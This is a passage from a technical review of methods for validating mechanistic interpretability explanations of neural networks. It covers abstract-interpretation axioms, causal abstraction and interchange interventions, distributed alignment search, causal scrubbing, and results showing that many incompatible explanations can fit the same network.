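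The second block evaluates the clauses. Its MLP has 512 neurons, but only 34 meaningfully affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Each one tends to activate when particular assignments satisfy the formula. Palumbo and colleagues therefore conclude that the network tests the possible assignments and answers "satisfiable" if any of them works. In their explanation, the last step is a logical OR over the 34 neurons.

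Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways because the neurons did not divide up the 32 assignments neatly. The simpler descriptions are disjunctions, in which a neuron is active if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. The others are small decision trees, which can also include exceptions. In one tree, for instance, neuron 36 is active if one particular assignment satisfies the formula and another does not.

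For the parser, the translation map α compares the activations at each clause with a typical representation of every possible clause and picks the closest. For the evaluator, α records whether each of the 34 neurons exceeds 0.5, and a second translation map, γ, sets the active neurons to 2 and the rest to zero.

Palumbo and colleagues report each ε as the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so lower is better.

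| Step of the explanation | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.0000374 | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 | 0.0418 |
| Evaluator, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Evaluator, disjunctions | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.00290 | 0.00290 |
| Final OR, with decision trees | 0.0128 | 0.00433 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |
| Final OR, with disjunctions | 0.00290 | 0.00433 | 0.00290 | 0.00433 |

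The parser's ε of 0.0000374 is the upper limit for zero failures in 80,000 formulas, so the explanation made no mistakes on them. This result treats "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. When Palumbo and colleagues required the correct order, ε rose to 0.849. They had good reason to ignore the order, because it makes no logical difference and has little effect on the second block. Still, the score went from perfect to very poor because of a decision about what counts as the same state.

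Even with a perfect parsing score, replacing the first block with the explanation changes up to 4.2% of the final answers. The typical clause representations leave out some information that the network uses, such as traces of earlier clauses. Checking replaceability therefore reveals an omission that checking equivalence does not.

### When the better description gives worse answers

The decision trees predict the evaluator's internal state much better than the disjunctions do, with an ε of 0.182 against 0.309. But they predict the final answer worse, with an ε of 0.0128 against 0.00290. Which explanation a researcher would choose therefore depends on whether they check only internal states or only outputs.

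The OR accounts for part of this. An internal state counts as correct only if all 34 neurons match, while the OR needs just one active neuron. If a formula activates five neurons and the explanation gets one of them wrong, the internal state is wrong but the answer doesn't change. For the decision-tree version, adding up the component errors gives a worst-case bound of about 0.19 on the final error, roughly fifteen times the measured value of 0.0128. The last step in this network removes most of the error.

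The published descriptions of the neurons suggest why the trees do worse. One example is the assignment that makes x₀ and x₂ true and the other three variables false. The disjunctions describe neurons 10, 416 and 492 as all active when this assignment satisfies the formula. The decision trees leave it out of all three descriptions, presumably because it does not raise any of the neurons above 0.5 reliably enough. If it is a formula's only solution, the trees predict that no neuron is active, and the OR returns "unsatisfiable". The network itself rarely makes mistakes, so it probably gets most such formulas right by adding several weak activations together, which an explanation that records each neuron as on or off cannot represent.

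The disjunctions would agree with the network on most formulas even if the two worked differently, because both come close to solving 2-SAT correctly. The disjunctions never call an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, since each one requires an assignment that works. The network is wrong on about 0.24% of formulas, and the explanation's disagreement with it is not much higher, at most 0.29%. Agreement on outputs is therefore rather weak evidence about how a network does its task when the network is good at it.

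Some of the explanation's accuracy also comes from the concretisation map, γ. When Palumbo and colleagues used the lower activation level in γ as well as in α, replacing the first two parts changed up to 24.9% of answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the disjunctions. Under the OR, one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable". In the real network, a neuron at 0.5 with the smallest of the relevant weights adds only about 1.5 to the score for "satisfiable", while other parts of the block can lower that score by nearly 6, so the network often needs several moderately active neurons. The OR becomes nearly true when γ sets each active neuron to 2. Palumbo and colleagues disclose this amplification, but it means that the low replaceability errors depend on both the explanation and γ.

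*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a similar conflict in circuits from pretrained language models. The usual faithfulness score measures a circuit while an intervention alters the rest of the model, so a circuit that performs well under the alteration can score higher than one that better reproduces the intact model's behaviour. In comparisons between pairs of candidate circuits on four tasks, a KL-divergence faithfulness score ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of cases, depending on the search method.

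### Adding errors on purpose

The parser's explanation made no mistakes in the original study, so Palumbo and colleagues introduced errors to test whether they would build up. In the version with decision trees, they replaced each clause in the parser's output with a random one 1% of the time. Since a formula has ten clauses, about 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of formulas should contain at least one random clause.

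| Step | Component equivalence, before and after | Prefix equivalence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.0000374, 0.0942 | 0.0000374, 0.0955 |
| Evaluator | 0.182, 0.182 | 0.182, 0.212 |
| Final OR | 0.00433, 0.00433 | 0.0128, 0.0315 |

Component equivalence worsens at the faulty step but not at later ones, because each later step starts from the network's true state. Under prefix equivalence, the error carries forward to the final step, where disagreement with the network more than doubles. The replaceability axioms show the same pattern. For the final OR, prefix replaceability worsens from 0.0128 to 0.0318, while component replaceability stays at 0.00433.

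From the component scores alone, a researcher would know that the parser was wrong on about 9% of formulas, but not how much this affected the final result. Adding the component errors gives an upper limit of about 28% on the final disagreement, roughly nine times the measured 3.15%. Checking the prefix axioms is worth the extra work because it can reveal that a small early error ruins the result or that a large one is harmless. However, this experiment covers only three steps, so it doesn't show how errors build up over the dozens of layers in a large language model.

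### Modular addition and the choice of rounding

Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. According to this explanation, the network represents a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, then uses trigonometric identities to combine these into the sines and cosines of the sum. For each possible answer c, it adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w. It then picks the c with the largest total, which is the correct answer.

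Sines and cosines take continuous values, but the axioms require exact equality. If the network computes a cosine as 0.7071 and the explanation gives 0.7072, the two count as different. Without grouping nearby values, ε is 1 for both equivalence axioms, which means the explanation fails on essentially every input.

For the first step, Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values to three decimal places. For the second, they treated two states as the same if they had identical effects on everything that follows, in both the network and the explanation. This gave an ε of 0.000335, which again corresponded to no failures in the test set. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, ε for the equivalence axioms went back to 1.

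These scores are for the same network and explanation. An ε of 1 is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the second step produces ten numbers and all ten must match after rounding. If each were off by 0.05, it would round to a different tenth about half the time, and all ten would match on only about one input in a thousand. Errors twenty times larger would give almost the same score. Rounding can also count a small error as a mismatch and a larger one as a match, since 0.349 and 0.351 round to different tenths while 0.26 and 0.34 round to the same one.

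Palumbo and colleagues introduced the equivalence axioms to check that the explanation's intermediate states match the network's, because they consider looking only at outputs a weakness of other methods. But if two states count as the same whenever they lead to the same outputs, the axioms mostly check outputs again, and the perfect score is weaker evidence that the intermediate states match. They acknowledge this trade-off and say that the simpler rounding indicates that the explanation does not fully capture the network's behaviour.

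The replaceability axioms do not depend on the grouping, so the evidence that the explanation can stand in for the network is unaffected. The evidence that it describes the network's internal states is much weaker. Reporting the typical size of the mismatch alongside ε would help readers tell a small mismatch from a large one, although it would reintroduce distances and the problem of how much later parts amplify an error.

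### Redundant components

The four axioms in their basic form apply to chains, in which each step receives input only from the step before it. Real networks have many components that run in parallel. Palumbo and colleagues show how to rewrite such a network as a chain by having each step pass on all the values computed so far, and also give versions of the axioms that apply directly to branching networks.

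In a branching network, one component can hide an error about another. Suppose two attention heads compute the same thing, later layers can use either copy, and the explanation is wrong about both heads. If a researcher replaces either head alone with its description, the output doesn't change, because the other head still supplies the right information. The explanation passes both tests, and the error becomes visible only when the researcher replaces both heads at once. Comparing each head's state with its description might expose the error sooner, but only if α recovers the state accurately, and the modular-addition study illustrates that this comparison can be hard to set up. Barez and colleagues describe redundant pathways in networks, so this problem is unlikely to be rare.

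One remedy is to treat the two heads as a single component, so that one cannot compensate for the other when it is replaced. But the researcher then cannot check the heads separately and has to know in advance which heads are redundant. The more general remedy is to replace every combination of components. Twenty components have more than a million combinations, and Palumbo and colleagues say that their preliminary axiom for this case cannot be evaluated efficiently.

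Palumbo and colleagues encountered the same issue with a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the published explanation, some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining one to the output. Several heads do each job, and the explanation does not specify how the network combines their results. The network could plausibly keep every copy, keep only the latest, or take a weighted mixture. The explanation also does not specify whether the suppressing heads pass on the repeated name itself, its position, or both. Palumbo and colleagues sketched how the axioms would apply but did not calculate an ε, because the explanation was not yet complete enough to run as a program.

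## Causal abstraction

Palumbo and colleagues compare an explanation's states and outputs with those of the network. Causal abstraction, the most developed formal account of mechanistic explanation, also requires the two to match under intervention, when a researcher changes a value partway through the network and makes the corresponding change in the explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the account in full in *Causal Abstraction*. They present activation patching, ablation, circuit analysis and several other methods as special cases, including abstract interpretation, the program analysis method that Palumbo and colleagues borrowed.

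### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and one mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. For example, an algorithm that computes (a + b) + c has inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable P and an output S. Its mechanisms are P = a + b and S = P + c. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and nonlinear functions that produce them.

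The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm computes P = 3 and S = 6. If a researcher sets P to 10, P no longer depends on a and b, and S becomes 13.

To compare a network L with an algorithm H, the researcher needs two translations. The alignment map τ turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

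τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state gives the same state of the algorithm as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. The two routes therefore form a commuting diagram.

In the most common version, constructive abstraction, the researcher assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate, non-overlapping group of neurons and may leave some neurons unassigned. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish. An abstraction can therefore omit much of the network's detail, as long as the network and the algorithm always match.

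For the machine that doubles its input and then adds 1, the rival explanation, "add a half, then double", failed an ablation test that set both intermediate values to zero without translating between them. The translation τ halves the machine's intermediate value and adds a half. Setting the machine's value to zero therefore corresponds to setting the explanation's value to τ(0) = 0.5, and both then return 1. Under causal abstraction, the rival explanation counts as a description of the same steps in different units.

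### An interchange intervention on a sum

An interchange intervention applies activation patching to the network and the algorithm in parallel. In each, it takes a value from the run on one input, the source, and inserts it into the run on another input, the base.

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it computes a + b first and holds the result in a component N. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 6, 2).

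1. On the base, the algorithm computes P = 3 and returns 6.
2. On the source, it computes P = 10 and returns 12.
3. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base again with P set to 10, and it returns 10 + 3 = 13.
4. The researcher copies N's activation from the network's source run into its base run and checks whether the network also returns 13.

The result depends on what N really holds.

| What N holds | Value on the base | Value on the source | Network's output after the swap |
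|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 5 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| The whole sum | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the output | any | any | 6 |

The algorithm predicts 13, which is not the right answer for either input, so if the network returns 13, that is fairly specific evidence for the hypothesis. The inserted value also comes from an actual run of the network, which avoids one problem with setting activations to zero. However, the network may never produce that value together with the base run's other activations.

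A single swap can still mislead. If the source is (4, 6, 6), the algorithm again returns 10 + 3 = 13 after the swap, and a network that stores b + c in N also returns 1 + 12 = 13. The two outputs agree whenever a and c change by the same amount, so researchers need to test many pairs of inputs.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

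accuracy = number of swaps with matching outputs ÷ number of swaps tested.

If the base and the source are always the same input, this reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

For the network that holds b + c in N, the incorrect hypothesis that N holds a + b still has nonzero accuracy. When all the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, its accuracy is 6.7%, because a and c change by the same amount 6.7% of the time. When the inputs are only 0 or 1, its accuracy is 37.5%. A score therefore means little without a baseline for the task, and scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

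The measure is also weaker than the definition of abstraction, which requires all the algorithm's variables to match, not only its output. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one of many graded measures, in which the researcher chooses how to compare states, which interventions to test and how to summarise the results. A researcher concerned with safety might report the worst case instead of the average.

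Geiger and colleagues give an example in which they could test every swap. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then whether the two results agree. The researchers set a small network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm, which has no variable for the network's second hidden layer. With three shapes and four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. They ran code to confirm that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

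### Finding a variable spread over several neurons

When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task instead of setting its weights by hand, they could not tell from the weights whether it followed the algorithm. When polysemantic neurons jointly encode a value, swapping whole neurons swaps too much or too little information.

For example, suppose a network that computes (a + b) + c has two neurons:

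- h₁ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c
- h₂ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c

The network returns 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals a + b + c. On the base (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 0.6 and 4.2, and on the source (4, 6, 2) they hold 6.8 and 7.6. Swapping only h₁ gives 7.24, swapping only h₂ gives 10.76, and swapping both gives 12. None of these matches the algorithm's answer of 13, so the hypothesis fails for every choice of neurons.

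However, 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ is exactly a + b. If the researcher changes this combination from 3 to 10 and leaves the part that encodes c unchanged, the neurons become 6.2 and 8.4, and the network returns 13. The network encodes a + b along a direction in activation space that is at an angle to both neurons' axes.

An intervention of this kind changes part of a neuron's value and keeps the rest. Geiger and colleagues compare it to changing one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 9 turns 347 into 397, so the result depends on the old value. The digits still behave like separate variables. Changes to different digits give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same digit overrides the first. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to all interventions with these two properties.

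Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such directions. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm and picks the variable to look for, such as P = a + b.
2. They choose a layer of the network and decide how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
3. They start with some rotation of the layer's activations, which gives a new set of coordinates.
4. They rotate the activations from a base run and a source run, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
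5. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's.
6. They adjust the rotation to reduce this gap and repeat the process over many inputs, without changing the network's weights.

The researcher should then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search did not use. On the trained shapes network, the method found a rotation under which the natural algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

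A rotation can only find values that lie along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues mention "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks, which may require a nonlinear translation. But allowing more translations makes the test easier to pass. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that looser limits may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and that with no limits the test becomes trivial.

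### Causal scrubbing

If the hypothesis is right, an interchange intervention should usually change the output as predicted, while the replacements in causal scrubbing, proposed by Chan and colleagues in 2022, should leave the output intact.

Suppose the network is adding 1, 2 and 3. The researcher replaces N's activation with one from another input where a + b is also 3, such as (3, 0, 8), and replaces the activation of the component that supplies c with one from another input where c is 3. Everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets activations from random inputs. The output should still be 6 if N holds a + b, but it will usually change if N holds b + c instead.

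This has the advantage of testing whether the supposedly irrelevant parts are irrelevant. But the researcher uses the algorithm only to choose the replacements and never intervenes on it. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the test therefore does not show that interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm.

Later work has largely incorporated causal scrubbing rather than replaced it. Geiger and colleagues describe it as a case of approximate abstraction, in which the high-level model has only an input, an output and a switch that records whether scrubbing is on. Interchange interventions add the missing correspondence between intermediate variables and parts of the network, and distributed alignment search (2023) also covers values spread over several neurons.

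### Abstractions as natural transformations

Two recent papers restate causal abstraction in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Both describe a model as a functor, which assigns a function or a probability distribution to each part of a wiring diagram and preserves the connections between parts. They define an abstraction as a natural transformation between two such models.

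A natural transformation is a set of translations, one for each kind of value, that give the same result whether they are applied before or after any process in the model. For example, suppose the detailed model adds whole numbers, and the translation keeps only whether a number is odd or even. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which is odd. Translating first gives "odd plus even", which is also odd. The two results match for every pair of whole numbers, so the translation is natural.

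Now suppose the translation keeps only whether a number is small (below 10) or large (at least 10). Both 7 + 4 and 2 + 3 become "small plus small", but the first sum is large and the second is small. No rule for adding these labels can match the detailed model, so the translation is not natural.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, apply this condition to each mechanism in the high-level model. For a variable A, running the low-level mechanism and translating its output must give the same result as translating its inputs and running the high-level mechanism. For causal models with probabilistic mechanisms, they present a proof that this holds exactly when the two models agree on the effects of all interventions.

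They also work out which simplified causal graphs are possible. A researcher can merge two variables, or delete one and connect its inputs directly to whatever it affects, but cannot delete a variable that directly affects two others, because this would hide a common cause.

Neural networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions. For example, three concepts along different directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so changing one can disturb another. Englberger and Dhami loosen the rule for combining variables so that their framework can describe this case, but this does not separate the concepts.

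Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, start from queries, which are questions that a model can be used to answer, such as "what is the output if P is set to 10?" In an abstraction, each high-level query must correspond to at least one low-level query, and the result must be the same whether translation comes before or after the query. By changing the set of queries, Lorenz and Tull recover constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and several other versions as special cases. The framework also covers models that are not causal in the usual sense, including quantum circuits.

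### A stronger condition on single mechanisms

Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stricter kind of abstraction that applies to a model's components as well as its queries. For each high-level component c, the researcher must identify a diagram of low-level components, π(c), such that

c(τ(x)) = τ(π(c)(x)) for every low-level input x.

When the components are causal mechanisms, Lorenz and Tull call this mechanism-level abstraction.

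A small example shows how the stricter condition differs from checking queries. Suppose an algorithm stores its input x and then reports whether the stored number is even, while a network stores x + 2 and then reports whether that number is even. Suppose also that the translation leaves all numbers unchanged and the queries concern only the final answer. The network and the algorithm agree on every input, because adding 2 does not affect whether a number is even. They also agree whenever a researcher sets the stored number to the same value in both. But the stricter condition fails here because the first mechanisms do not match. On an input of 3, the algorithm stores 3 and the network stores 5. A translation that subtracts 2 from the network's stored number would fix the mismatch.

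This condition makes causal abstraction similar to compositional refinement, in which a researcher restructures a model into different parts without changing its overall function. In the strictest case, τ changes nothing, so each high-level component equals a diagram of low-level components, and replacing the component with that diagram is an exact refinement. Lorenz and Tull give the example of implementing each causal mechanism directly as a neural network. Tull also helped propose compositional interpretability in 2024, which helps explain the link.

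Lorenz and Tull say that Englberger and Dhami's definition, after a necessary correction, amounts to this stricter condition. They leave open how often it holds for typical abstractions. The question matters in practice because nothing obvious in training keeps the parts of one high-level mechanism in a network separate from the parts of another.

### Testing a hypothesis or searching for parts

Causal abstraction and compositional refinement have different starting points. Gauderis and colleagues object that causal abstraction requires someone to supply the explanation first. Distributed alignment search only partly answers this objection. It can find where a network holds an algorithm's variables, but a researcher must still propose the algorithm, and few people would have proposed the one that the modular-addition network uses. If the score is low, the researcher learns that the hypothesis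 is wrong or that the search looked in the wrong place, but not what the network does instead.

In compositional refinement, the researcher starts with the network and looks for a way to divide it into parts that have short descriptions. This could reveal an algorithm that nobody had thought of, but a large network can be divided in an enormous number of ways, and a search may miss the useful ones.

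A causal abstraction can describe one behaviour and ignore everything else, so it is easier to apply to a large model than a compositional explanation, which has to cover every component. Covering every component is far more work, but it is more useful for ruling out a hidden mechanism.

Researchers could combine the two by using refinement to propose parts and interchange interventions to test what those parts do. Lorenz and Tull's stricter condition would help connect the results, but it is exact and does not include the error tolerance or the preference for short descriptions that Gauderis and colleagues require.

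### Whether causal evidence generalises

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should match each claim to the kind of causal evidence that supports it. They use Judea Pearl's classification, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

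A researcher might claim that a language model has a mechanism for refusing harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations establishes only an association. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the mechanism will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A counterfactual claim concerns one prompt, for example that a particular change would have made the model refuse a request it answered.

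In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as claiming more than the evidence supports. This figure depends on how the study classified ordinary verbs. For example, it sometimes treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers probably mean something weaker by it. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the mismatches "potential" and attribute them to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

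They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a specific activation, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with that activation changed and see what the network does. Claims about concepts are harder to test, such as what the model would have done if it had not regarded a request as harmful. The researcher has to know which change to the activations alters that judgement and nothing else.

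Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Google DeepMind team's pragmatic approach. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. This is a good reason to choose proxies carefully, but it does not show that researchers need a full causal model to do so.

Their examples of failure include probes that stop working on unfamiliar data, steering directions that become unreliable, and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. Steering and editing are interventions, so causal evidence does not guarantee that a finding will generalise. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers must also state the assumptions under which an effect should carry over to new conditions. An explanation of the network that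 adds three numbers could achieve perfect interchange intervention accuracy on single digits even if the network used a completely different method for larger numbers.

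## Why many incompatible explanations can pass the same tests

A machine doubles its input x and then adds 1. The rival explanation "add ½, then double" passes every test, including interventions, if a researcher translates the machine's intermediate value y = 2x into y/2 + ½. If the researcher sets the machine's intermediate value to any number v, the machine returns v + 1. The matching change sets the explanation's intermediate value to v/2 + ½, and doubling that also gives v + 1.

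An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and criteria rule out all its rivals. Whether the machine's steps are identifiable depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows.

| Proposed explanation | Its intermediate value | Translation from y | Kind of map it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double, then add 1 | 2x | y | None |
| Triple, then take two thirds and add 1 | 3x | 1.5y | Scaling |
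| Add a half, then double | x + ½ | y/2 + ½ | Scaling and shifting |
| Double and add 1, then do nothing | 2x + 1 | y + 1 | Shifting |
| Cube, then take the cube root, double it and add 1 | x³ | y³/8 | A curve |

If the researcher allows no translation, only the correct explanation passes. If the researcher allows straight-line maps, loosely called linear, three others pass too. Tripling is arguably the same computation as doubling in different units. That is harder to argue for "double and add 1, then do nothing", which puts the whole computation in the first step. Someone who relied on this explanation to remove the "+ 1" would look for it in the wrong place.

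Interchange interventions can't distinguish any of the five explanations from the others. In this machine the intermediate value determines the output, so copying that value from another run always gives that run's output, whichever explanation one believes.

### Any algorithm can fit almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under five assumptions, if a researcher may use any one-to-one alignment map on each layer, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. This holds for interchange interventions on any number of variables.

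| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one by one | True of texts and digital images |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights, ignoring rounding, but some networks merge inputs |
| At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer | Can fail if a language model is too narrow for its vocabulary, though this seems rare in practice |
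| The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and one to spare in each layer | Likely for a large network and a reasonable algorithm |
| The network gives the right answer on every input | Only roughly true of most trained networks |

The proof constructs the alignment map one layer at a time.

1. List all the activation patterns that can occur at the layer. This is possible because one can list the inputs.
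2. Give each pattern new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the whole pattern. There are always enough real numbers to do this.
3. Assign one coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables in that layer, and keep a spare one as a record of earlier variables. Each coordinate identifies the whole pattern, so it also determines the value of its variable.
4. Decide what happens after a swap. Swapping one coordinate usually gives a mixture that no ordinary run produces, so the map is still free to translate this mixture into any unused activations. Choose some that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer.

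For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and two coordinates each identify the whole input. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 6, 2). After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the other still identifies the base. One map translates this pair of coordinates into activations that make the network output (4 + 6) + 3 = 13, which supports the hypothesis that the network stores a + b. A different map translates the same pair into activations that make it output 1 + (6 + 2) = 9, which supports the hypothesis that it stores b + c. Both hypotheses pass every swap because each map already contains the answers that its hypothesis predicts.

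Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is extreme overfitting. They prove that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited amount of data. The proof also requires infinitely precise numbers, but a 32-bit activation has only about four billion possible values, far too few to give every long text a different one.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers can find such maps in practice. They compared three kinds of map. The first leaves the neurons as they are, the second is linear and essentially rotates the activations, and the third is a small reversible neural network, which can also bend the activation space.

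They first trained a small network to check whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network computes the two comparisons early and then combines them. But with the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the comparisons are computed.

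The search failed for an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because the activations seem to identify the first object. The maps in the theorem may therefore be hard to find even when they exist.

The results on untrained networks are more worrying. The network that compares pairs still reached over 80% with random weights and the most complex map. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the task that the GPT-2 circuit solves, which is to name the recipient when one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm records which of the two names is repeated, then returns the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the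 algorithm also aligned with the smaller models. It aligned perfectly with models of every size when their weights were random.

The 410-million-parameter model begins to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Its alignment depended heavily on the map.

| Alignment map | Interchange intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Follows the model's own performance and is close to perfect only at the end |
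| Reversible network with 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training continues |
| Reversible network with 4 layers | Near-perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network with 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |

An untrained model has no method for choosing names, so a perfect score can't be evidence of one. The score must come from the map, which the researchers trained to rearrange activations until the model's output matched the algorithm's. Linear maps are less prone to this, but they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had also learned some of the task.

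### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, but allowing any map makes the test trivial. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The dilemma is more serious if networks often use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a linear map can pick out the plane that contains a circle, so these cases don't clearly require a non-linear map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This gives some support to linear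 maps, although researchers who mostly search with linear maps are unlikely to find counterexamples.

Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can learn a property itself instead of revealing that the network encodes it. Some responded by testing how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others by measuring the description length of the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled. They recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear.

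### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The maps in the theorem are contrived, so allowing only simple maps might leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate.

A researcher can find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts, a strategy called "where-then-what". Alternatively, the researcher can propose an algorithm and then look for a place in the network that implements it, as in distributed alignment search. This strategy is called "what-then-where".

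The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For instance, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check that either the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not.

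A single neuron can be interpreted as different logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds the network's two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues accept an interpretation only if it is consistent, meaning that translating activations into gate values and then applying the gates gives the same result as running the network and then translating. This rules out some labels but leaves many. For example, if the network computes XOR and the only other neuron feeding the output computes AND, labelling this one AND too loses the difference between "neither input" and "exactly one input", so no output gate can compute XOR.

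| Strategy | Explanations of one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Where-then-what | 85 circuits with no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total |
| What-then-where | 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, for only two candidate algorithms |

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. Under 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

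Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity. The reduction was statistically significant only up to four gates. Training to a lower error also seemed unlikely to solve the problem.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list the circuits in the whole network, but they found 3,209 that worked in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

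The totals are undercounts in one respect, because in these larger comparisons the search skipped the densest circuits and never spread a gate over several neurons when interpreting a circuit. But Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network with redundant pathways could run the algorithm in both places, so two such explanations don't necessarily contradict each other. The stronger evidence is that both candidate algorithms for XOR had perfect mappings in the same network. An unusually flexible map can't explain this, since the mappings only grouped neurons and divided their activations into ranges.

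### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique, since several may serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying entities but give the same predictions.

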